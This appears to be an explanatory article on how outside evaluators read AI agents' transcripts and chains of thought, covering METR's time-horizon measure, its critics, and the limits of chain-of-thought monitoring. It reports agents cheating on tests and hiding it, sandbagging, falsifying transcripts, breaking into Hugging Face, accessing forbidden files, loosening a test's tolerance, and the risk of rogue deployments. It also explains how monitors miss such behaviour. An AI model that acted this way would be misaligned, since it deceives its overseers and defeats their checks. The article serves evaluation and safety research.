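# Monitoring the prompts and chains of thought of AI agents in external evaluations

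## AI agents, the records they leave, and the outsiders who test them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal. A chatbot typically answers a question and stops, whereas an agent can open a file, run a command, read the result and use it to choose the next step, sometimes thousands of times. The software around the model, called the scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer, brings back the results, keeps some memory between steps and ends the run when a budget of time, money or text runs out.

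The companies that build these models test them, as do outside evaluators, which are organisations other than the developer that test a model or investigate its behaviour. Their standard result has been a score, usually the share of tasks an agent completed. Increasingly, they also read the agent's instructions and the reasoning it wrote while it worked, to learn why it acted as it did and how autonomous it was. Autonomy here means whether the agent needed human help and whether anyone had asked for what it did. It is still unclear how far these records can answer those questions.

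### One short run, part by part

In a hypothetical example, a shop has a small program that calculates delivery charges, and one of the program's automated tests fails. An evaluator asks an agent to fix the program.

The scaffold first gives the model its standing instructions: it has a command line, a file editor and fifty steps, and it must work out the repair itself without looking up a solution. The model then receives the task, which is to correct a £2 undercharge on parcels over 20 kilograms so that the failing test passes. Both texts are part of the prompt, which is everything the model receives, including what tools, people or other agents send it during the run. Without the prompt, a reader of the record can't see what people asked for or ruled out, and so can't tell a disobedient act from an ordered one. Recovering the whole prompt can take work because, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues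 (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, parts of it come from the test's designers, the scaffold and the model's provider.

Next the model writes some reasoning. The weight bands probably overlap at 20 kilograms, it writes, but the project's version history may already hold a repaired copy, and checking there would be quicker. This is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before or between its actions. It can show a plan or a motive before any action reflects it. (Whether it accurately reports the process behind the behaviour is a separate and difficult problem.)

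The model then issues a tool call, here a command that lists all saved versions of the file. Tool calls show what the agent did, whatever reasons it wrote down. The tool output is a list that includes a later version labelled "fix weight band". Tool outputs show what information the agent had received at each point, which can include things the evaluator never meant to reveal. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a safety test called AgentHarm whose error messages revealed that it was a test by displaying a folder path containing the word "benchmark".

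The agent copies the later version into place, runs the tests and submits its final answer, which says that the boundary of the 20-kilogram band was wrong, that it is now right and that all tests pass. This is true, but the answer omits where the correction came from. The automatic grader checks only the tests and awards a full mark. Final answers show how an agent reports its work, and a reader who compares them with the tool calls can see what the agent left out.

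A transcript records the prompts, actions, tool outputs and, where available, chain of thought from one such run. Real agents have taken shortcuts like the one in the example. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that accessed the future state of a codebase through its version history, and they note that an analyst needs the full set of instructions as well as the actions to classify such a case.

Few real transcripts are this short, so evaluators use monitors. A monitor is a person or, more often, a second AI model that reads transcripts and flags specified behaviour. Programs that search for fixed phrases can do part of the job. Dubois and colleagues note that automated readers can work while the agent is running or afterwards. In the delivery-charge run, a monitor looking for forbidden lookups would need both the standing instructions and the tool call, because the final answer alone would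 not reveal the lookup.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

A raw chain of thought is the original text the model wrote. Most users of commercial systems never see it. The product typically shows them a shorter version written by another model, or no reasoning at all. For the run above, a summary might read "examining the weight bands and applying a correction". That is accurate, but it leaves out the sentence about the version history. Someone who has only the summary cannot know whether the model never wrote that sentence or the summariser dropped it.

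The difference between raw and paraphrased reasoning matters enough that careful investigators label which one they are quoting. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both nonprofit research groups, examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, marks passages of reasoning as raw or paraphrased. In one paraphrase, an agent notes that traces of other users in a shared store are "important". A raw passage from an agent that had just found other agents to talk to begins "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". A paraphrase would probably have removed the capital letters, though it's hard to say what, if anything, they are evidence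 of.

Sometimes the transcript leaves out the agent's reasoning altogether. Dubois and colleagues write that access to the reasoning depends on the model and the set-up. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a typical transcript as the task instruction, the agent's commentary messages, its tool calls and their outputs. Two evaluators can therefore both report having read the transcripts when they have read rather different things. Even a complete transcript can be inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though always on a small scale.

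### The outside evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is the group most closely associated with measuring how long a task an agent can complete. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard, and it grew out of evaluation work at the Alignment Research Center. METR's published list of evaluations runs from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It labels most of them as partnerships with the developer, but it labels those of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models "no company involvement". METR is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of the free model access they provide. It therefore depends on the companies mostly for access, and the terms of that access vary from one engagement to the next.

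The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it much larger than METR, which had around 35 employees in a count cited by Business Standard. AISI tests leading models before their release under arrangements with the developers, and it publishes much of its testing software. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also built AI-assisted tools for reading transcripts, which it uses to find cheating in its own evaluations.

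Apollo Research focuses more narrowly on scheming, which *About Apollo* defines as advanced AI systems "covertly pursuing misaligned objectives". In 2024 it tested o1 for OpenAI before the model's public release. A model's final answer is nearly useless for this kind of work, because a scheming model would by definition look well behaved. In 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. It also builds Watcher, a monitoring product for coding agents, so it now has a commercial as well as a scientific stake in monitoring.

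Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works mainly on what it named AI control, meaning ways to manage AI agents safely even if the agents are trying to act against their developers. Monitors are therefore its central concern, and it has joined METR in stress-testing the ones OpenAI uses internally. For the Hugging Face investigation, the two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with them and kept the right to redact non-public information from what they published.

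### Why they went beyond the score

An agent can fail a task for reasons other than lack of ability. AISI read through 6,390 attempts by agents built on nine models at 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy detector in 30%. Several often gave up on hard tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said in effect that the task could not be solved with the information given. The pass rate counts all of these outcomes as failures, along with those of agents that tried everything and did not know how to solve the task.

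The test may also be at fault. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service clerk, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise comes from the method, because the team began its search with tasks that almost every agent had failed. Still, they checked the flagged tasks by hand, and with half its tasks in doubt, the test was not measuring what its users thought it was.

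Scores can also be too high. Cheating, or reward hacking, means getting a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The rates in its hacking evaluations ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. They did not reliably admit to it when asked, and their chains of thought often did not mention it. An evaluator who reads only the chains of thought will therefore miss cases that the tool calls would show.

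Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. They are replying to the objection that success through an unforeseen shortcut should still count, because finding the shortcut shows some ability. Their reply seems right for the delivery-charge program. The agent showed that it could find a repair in a version history, but its full mark is poor evidence that it could fix a fault that nobody had fixed before.

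Chains of thought can also reveal deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite one in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that scoring too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, "so we should intentionally answer incorrectly". They also cite a case in which o3 considered underperforming but gave an honest answer. A grader can't tell from the answer alone that o3 considered underperforming, but an evaluator deciding how far to trust the next score would want to know.

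A score also doesn't show whether the model recognised that it was being evaluated, which may change how it behaves. The transcript sometimes does. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes transcript-reading software with a ready-made monitor that searches for signs of this recognition.

### Three senses of autonomy

People use "autonomous" for at least three properties of an agent, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

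The length of task an agent can complete is usually expressed as the time a skilled person would need for it, and the standard measure is the time horizon. An agent scores high on length alone if it converts a large program to a new programming language, which would take an engineer a month, but an engineer corrects it every hour and it only follows the plan it was given.

Independence from help is how much of a task the agent completes without human correction or intervention. An agent that corrects one misspelt word in a file, exactly as instructed and without anyone stepping in, has this independence but little else.

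Initiative is how far an agent pursues goals or takes actions without being told to. It can be high even when the task is short and the agent needs human help. For example, an agent told to check an invoice might decide on its own to send the customer an apology. Sending it is a two-minute job, and a person has to correct the address and then the attachment before the message can go out.

Ordinary evaluations tend to measure task length and independence together, because the agent normally works alone and either finishes or doesn't. Completing a long task under those conditions is evidence of both. It isn't evidence of initiative, because judging initiative requires comparing what the agent did with what its prompts asked for, and a score includes neither. METR makes a related distinction in its own work. Historically it measured what agents can do on a computer, and more recently it has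 also looked for ways to assess whether agents might take actions that no human intended.

Initiative can also be partial. In the delivery-charge run, the evaluator set the goal and the agent chose only the means, which was to search the version history against instructions. The Hugging Face case followed the same pattern on a far larger scale. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 that joined the attack. They conclude that the main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked on the test OpenAI had set them.

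## Task completion time as a measure of what an agent can do

Task length is the only one of the three properties with a standard unit. METR reports a time horizon, which is the task length at which a model has a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure because ordinary test scores are hard to compare. Models reach the top of each new test sooner than they did the last, and there is no known way to relate 70% on an old test to 40% on a harder one, whereas an hour of work means roughly the same thing on both.

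The chart of horizons against release dates has become influential, although it is fitted to only a couple of hundred tasks, most of them in programming. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that progress is slowing or speeding up.

### From tasks to a curve

The method starts with a set of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues used 170. Of these, 66 are single-step questions that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from about a minute to about 30 hours. One is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and another is to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The remaining seven, from a collection called RE-Bench,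 are machine-learning research problems meant to take an expert eight hours each. Every task comes with instructions, any files it needs and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays skilled workers who know the field but have never seen the particular project to do each task, and records how long they take. The original study used more than 800 of these timings, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if METR has no successful timing.

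Next, an agent working alone attempts each of the same tasks repeatedly, because it may succeed once and fail the next time. The scoring program marks each attempt from 0 to 1. Where partial marks are possible, METR sets a threshold above which an attempt counts as a success. Each task then has both a success rate for the agent and a length in human time.

Agents usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, with a muddled stretch in between. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, through the results:

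probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so the step from one hour to two is as large as the step from four to eight. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half, whatever the value of b. Fitting the curve means finding the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that, for example, a set of crosswords in different sizes doesn't count too heavily.

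The idea comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that places people and questions on a single scale. Statisticians using the theory estimate a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. METR instead sets a task's difficulty in advance, using the time humans take to complete it, and much of the criticism concerns that step.

### What a horizon of nearly five hours meant

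In December 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the task suite METR then used, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures are now out of date.

Those two points are enough to recover the curve. The longer horizon is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a b of about 0.41. With that slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The formula then gives a probability for any length:

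| Human time for the task | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

An agent with a horizon of nearly five hours would fail more than a third of tasks that take a person two hours. Someone who needed it to succeed 19 times out of 20 could give it only tasks of about two minutes. The curve also implies a one-in-five chance of completing a full week's work, but this is extrapolation, because the original suite had no tasks much longer than 30 hours.

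Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly eleven times as long as its 80% horizon, so its success rate fell unusually slowly as tasks got longer. Its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models, and its advantage was mostly on longer tasks.

The nearly five hours are a person's working time. The time the agent takes does not affect the horizon, because the formula uses only the human time and whether the agent succeeded. MIT Technology Review said that people often misinterpret the chart because its measures are complicated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

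The estimate also depends on the task suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Most of the new values lay within the confidence intervals of the old ones, so changing the suite usually mattered less than the existing uncertainty.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but thinks the measure rests on a mistaken premise, that tasks can be ranked by how long people need. His example is a payment-processing program that must match transactions across time zones and currencies. It has a 3,000-word specification, and METR's data list its completion time as 23 hours and 37 minutes. A person may need a day for such a job partly because there is so much to read and type, which a language model can do quickly.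 Conversely, a puzzle that requires one odd insight might take a person ten minutes but be too hard for every model.

METR found that the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well whether agents will complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a short companion to the paper of the same name, suggests a reason. Agents seem to fail more often because they can't string many steps together than because they lack the skills for individual steps. If every step carries a small risk of a fatal mistake, the risk builds up over a longer task, so length is a reasonable stand-in for difficulty.

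Human completion time is an uneven measure of difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The relationship was close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

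This affects the worked example because 27 minutes falls inside the flat stretch, where success hardly changes with task length. There, a small change in the success rate changes the 80% horizon a lot. The 27-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 is therefore probably less reliable than it looks, and so is the slope calculated from it.

### The people behind the timings

The best-known criticism of the human completion times is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. Witkin points out that 140 engineers supplied the HCAST timings and that METR found them primarily through its staff's professional network. The horizon study used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from three acquaintances of METR to software engineers as a whole.

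This criticism of the sampling is hard to dispute, but it affects the horizons much more than the time they take to double. If METR's engineers were all twice as slow as typical ones, every task would look twice as long as it should and every horizon would be double its true value, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger who had AI write most of the code, estimates the size of both effects. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation tried.

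The blogger could not test whether METR had stronger engineers on its harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are compared with the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. Testing this would require data about individual engineers, which the blogger has asked METR to provide.

Witkin also objects that METR paid its engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more by taking longer. This is his weaker point, because he also reports that METR paid bonuses for success and speed. An engineer who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and one who beat everyone else's time received the full rate multiplied by that average. For someone on $80 an hour and a task with a four-hour average, taking an extra hour earns $80 but puts a $320 speed bonus at risk. Each task had only a few competitors,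 so most people had a fair chance of winning that bonus. Someone who had already fallen behind would still have an incentive to go slowly.

Accounting for failed attempts has the opposite effect. Only 286 of 558 HCAST attempts succeeded, and a task's "human time" is the average of the successful ones. It leaves out the rest, including people who worked for a long time and gave up. ErnestScribbler found that including failures lengthens the estimated task times and raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Skilled people attempting HCAST failed nearly as often as they succeeded, so an agent's 50% success rate may be less poor than it sounds.

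A larger uncertainty is whose completion times to use. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own code repairs both to outside contractors and to the people who maintained that code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A horizon of 289 minutes would fall to between 16 and 58 minutes if measured against maintainers at those ratios. The agents' results on those repairs were compatible with the horizons when the team used contractor times. The usual horizon is thus based on the speed of a competent newcomer, and someone deciding whether to give an agent an experienced employee's work should expect a much lower figure.

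METR has not accepted the general criticism of its method. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the study's authors has publicly explained why he thinks the central findings survive that criticism. The reanalysis gives him some support on the growth rate. It seems fair to allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction in the hours themselves, even before considering the choice between contractors and maintainers.

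### How closely the tasks resemble work

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. He takes most of his evidence from METR's own paper, in which Kwa and colleagues listed ways their tasks differ from ordinary work. A program can score every task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of opinion. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, and it seldom has to use scarce resources sparingly. A single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the agent's surroundings change only when the agent changes them.

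The team turned these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored the longer tasks on them. Witkin points out that none of the models tested, the latest of which were from early 2025, reached a 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks. He thinks METR should have made this its main result because the messier tasks are most like a software engineer's job.

Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks, even among tasks of equal length. But success rose at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This is good evidence against the view that progress will stall as soon as work becomes messy. The tidy tasks still raise the measured horizon in hours, though, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments could not rule out slower progress on the mix of tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job.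 Results from companies' own work also point towards shorter horizons. Agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on such work at minutes.

About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families in the horizon study. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished to limit this problem, but it can do little about solutions that were already online. An agent that remembers an answer is credited with completing a task of that length without doing the work. The effect on the curve is hard to estimate because remembered answers would raise scores on some tasks and not others.

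### Too few long tasks

By early 2026 the best agents were becoming too capable for the suite to measure well. Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The suite has since grown to 228 tasks, but only five are designed to take 16 hours or more.

Cost is one likely reason. At $50 to $100 an hour, a single attempt at a 16-hour task costs $800 to $1,600 before bonuses. If about half of all attempts fail, as they did in HCAST, three successful timings require about six attempts and cost roughly $4,800 to $9,600. A single attempt at a task that takes a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, would cost at least $8,350.

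The shortage of long tasks makes the estimates unstable. Suppose an agent completes almost every task under eight hours. Its horizon is then long, but these results hardly distinguish a horizon of 15 hours from one of 60, because either would produce many successes on the shorter tasks. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the five longest tasks. If the agent completes three of them instead of two, its odds on them rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. With the slope found for Opus 4.5, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by 1.5. If those five tasks alone determined the estimate, one extra success would therefore quadruple it. The other tasks reduce this effect, but not enough to make the estimate precise.

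METR's confidence intervals reflect this. To calculate them, METR draws a random set of task families, tasks and attempts from its data, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and measures how much the results vary. With five very long tasks, one draw may contain the same success three times, while another may contain no successes on these tasks.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). David Rein, a METR researcher, called the measurement "extremely noisy". He also explains the method in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The upper end of the interval is much further from the estimate than the lower end because the suite has plenty of tasks that show an agent can manage five hours, but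 very few that would show it cannot manage fifty.

METR therefore treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Others have tried to estimate longer horizons indirectly. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score: the 80% horizon doubles with about every five extra points. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar calculation from Anthropic's internal index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. These estimates assume that the relation between the index and the horizon continues to hold beyond the lengths METR's suite could check.

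### When the agent cheats

This measure depends on evaluators knowing which attempts succeeded. That was in doubt when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model exploited faults in the test set-up, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had never recorded a higher rate of cheating in a publicly available model.

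An evaluator who finds cheating, usually by reading transcripts, still has to decide how to count it. In an invented example, 12 attempts at 16-hour tasks produce three honest successes, five passes by cheating and four failures. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 25%, leaving them out gives 43% (three out of seven), and counting them as successes gives 67%. If these were the only data and the curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, the horizon would be about two and a half, ten and 52 hours respectively. The horizon grows about twentyfold while the success rate less than triples, because the curve is so shallow.

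The estimates for Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how cheating was counted. METR regarded none of them as a reliable measure of what the model could do. Counting a cheat as a failure is right if the question is whether the agent did the work as intended, but it may understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have done the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. Leaving cheats out avoids guessing, but if the agent cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining sample is skewed toward easier ones. Counting cheats as successes seems the least defensible choice for a measure of task length, because it credits the agent with work it avoided.

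METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not far above the existing state of the art and would not make fully automated AI research possible. This was an overall judgement, since the horizon estimates could have supported a much more dramatic conclusion.

### The November 2026 update

METR set out its current position on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence from public models on the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which is a fair description after Mythos Preview and Sol.

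The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and it adds open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports. The first addition addresses the shortage of long tasks, but it makes the chart depend more on estimates of how long people take. The open-ended tasks are a response to the limits of automatic scoring, which Witkin had pointed out, as had METR in its paper.

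METR had already moved in this direction in September. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it relied on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

The November results show capabilities still growing exponentially on tasks whose results a program can check. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months on the original chart. That matches the pace of recent years, but Kwa and colleagues had first reported about seven months for 2019 to 2025, with a possible acceleration in 2024. The models were weaker on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. The models were also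 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The difference fits what is known about how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, works best when a computer can check answers immediately, as it can in code and mathematics. Whether a research direction is promising can't be checked this way, or becomes clear only months later. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on them, though he thought a fuller understanding would need much more work. The zero for evaluation design would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human-written designs the same researchers would accept, since they might reject most of those as well.

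Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and appendices on estimating difficulty, timing people and diagnosing the horizon fits. Fithian had recommended six weeks earlier that people read horizons together with diagnostic plots, particularly as test suites add longer tasks. These plots can show whether human time still predicts which tasks an agent completes. If an agent fails a two-hour judgement task and completes a forty-hour programming task, a single curve fitted to both gives a horizon that doesn't describe the agent's performance on either task.

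The evaluation-design task is an extreme case. If an agent never succeeds at a kind of work, its success rate never crosses 50%, and the best-fitting horizon approaches zero however long the tasks are. METR can then conclude only that the horizon for that kind of work is probably shorter than the shortest task METR tried.

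## What a chain of thought can show about an agent's behaviour

A time horizon doesn't show how an agent completed its tasks or why it acted as it did. The chain of thought is the part of the transcript that looks most like an explanation. How much it reveals depends on two properties that people often treat as one.

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reports the process that produced the model's behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent cheated or whether a remark in the prompt swayed it. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the chain of thought. The study gives the example of a model that reasons truthfully in French for a monitor that doesn't know French. The chain of thought contains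 all the information, but this monitor can't use it.

### Two invented cases

An insurance company has an agent sort claims and forbids it to open customers' medical files. The agent writes that the injury date on a form is smudged, so it will take the date from the medical file, and then opens the file. The company reruns the claim with a clear form, and the agent opens the file just as often. It stops only when someone moves the file further down the folder. The smudge made no difference, so the chain of thought is unfaithful. A monitor looking for forbidden access would still flag the run, because the agent wrote what it was about to do. But if the company believed the stated reason and bought a better scanner, the agent would keep opening medical files.

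In the second case, an agent maintains a program that calculates invoices, and a test compares the totals with the correct ones to the nearest penny. The agent can't get the rounding right. It writes, accurately, that it will set the test's tolerance to 1e2 so that the totals pass. 1e2 means 100, so the test now accepts an invoice that is wrong by £100. The monitor misreads it as 1e-2, a hundredth, and lets the change through as routine. The chain of thought is faithful, and a more careful monitor would have caught the behaviour from the same text.

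Guan and colleagues argue that for most practical purposes nobody needs to establish that a chain of thought is faithful. That seems right for a company that only wants to stop agents from opening medical files. The argument is less helpful to an evaluator asking whether an agent acted on its own initiative, because the monitor then also has to predict the agent's motive.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines two further terms, legibility and coverage, which describe the text itself. Legibility is whether a person can follow the chain, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The Google DeepMind team wrote a prompt that any capable language model can use to score existing chains on both. They checked the scoring on chains they had deliberately degraded, and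 then found high scores for several leading models on difficult tests.

The insurance agent's chain would score well on legibility because it is clear, and on coverage because anyone who followed it would open the same file. A chain can therefore score well on both measures and still give a false reason. The invoice agent's chain would also score well if the scoring model could interpret the notation. Emmons and colleagues present their scores as a way for developers to track changes under ordinary conditions, alongside separate stress tests for models that try to avoid detection.

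Omissions are harder to classify than false statements. A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, for example that a professor favours answer D. If the hint changes the model's answer and the chain doesn't mention it, researchers count the chain as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this assumes a model's internal computation can be cleanly written out as a series of steps. Any written account leaves things out, and an incomplete account may be accurate in what it includes. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but the chain still doesn't show a monitor that the hint changed the answer.

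### Why some behaviour should be visible

The main reason to expect chains of thought to be useful for monitoring is that models often need them to solve problems. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and a standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each one. If a problem needs more steps than fit into that computation, the model has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and read them back, using the chain as working memory.

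The necessity argument builds on this, starting from the premise that some tasks are too hard for a given model without written reasoning. If the model does such a task anyway, the argument goes, its written reasoning must have carried the information that mattered. If a monitor can also read that information, it can detect any misbehaviour hard enough to require written reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, credit the distinction between tasks that require written reasoning and tasks that don't to another 2025 paper led by Emmons, although they dispute its conclusion. On that paper's account, earlier experiments had found uninformative chains because the tasks were easy, so the model had already reached an answer internally and wrote the chain afterwards as a justification.

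METR tested the argument in August 2025 with questions that a model could not feasibly answer without a clue. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* describes the aim as detecting automatically when a model uses such a clue. When the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it. The experiment supports all three premises, at least for clues. An important limitation is that the monitor was looking for the very thing the model had to reason about.

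Some chains of thought contain no sign of an agent's misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues found such chains in tests where tools fail or essential information is missing, so the agent can't complete the task. The agent misbehaves if it claims to have completed the task or hides that it couldn't. Telling a user that a job is finished takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to work it out in writing.

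The first premise also has a limit, which changes with each new model. To measure it, Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, gave models easy mathematics problems and required an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. He fitted METR's curve to the results to estimate a 50% time horizon for unwritten reasoning. If that horizon were three minutes for some model, the necessity argument would hardly apply to misbehaviour that a person could think through in one minute.

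Greenblatt's unit is less reliable than METR's because he had no timings of people. He instead asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long the median participant in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, would need for each problem, and he thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other kinds of silent reasoning, since a model that multiplies well without writing anything down may be bad at planning a deception that way. Even if the figures in minutes are unreliable, a rise in them still means that fewer tasks satisfy the first premise.

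The argument is most reassuring about long and complicated misconduct. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Keeping such a deployment going against active countermeasures would presumably take extended planning, which a monitor has the best chance of seeing, but a small one might need much less planning.

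### Three ways to test a monitor

To measure monitorability, a researcher has to know what the agent did without relying on its chain of thought. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test, which differ in how they establish what the agent did.

Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt and compare many runs with and without the change. In one set, a model predicts a patient's diagnosis from real, anonymised case data, and the altered prompt adds the patient's opinion of what is wrong. In another, the model gives advice on money or parenting with or without the user's gender in its stored memory. If the answers shift, the change in the prompt caused it, and the monitor has to find signs of that influence. Guan and colleagues also use this design to study sandbagging, by telling the model it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous subjects.

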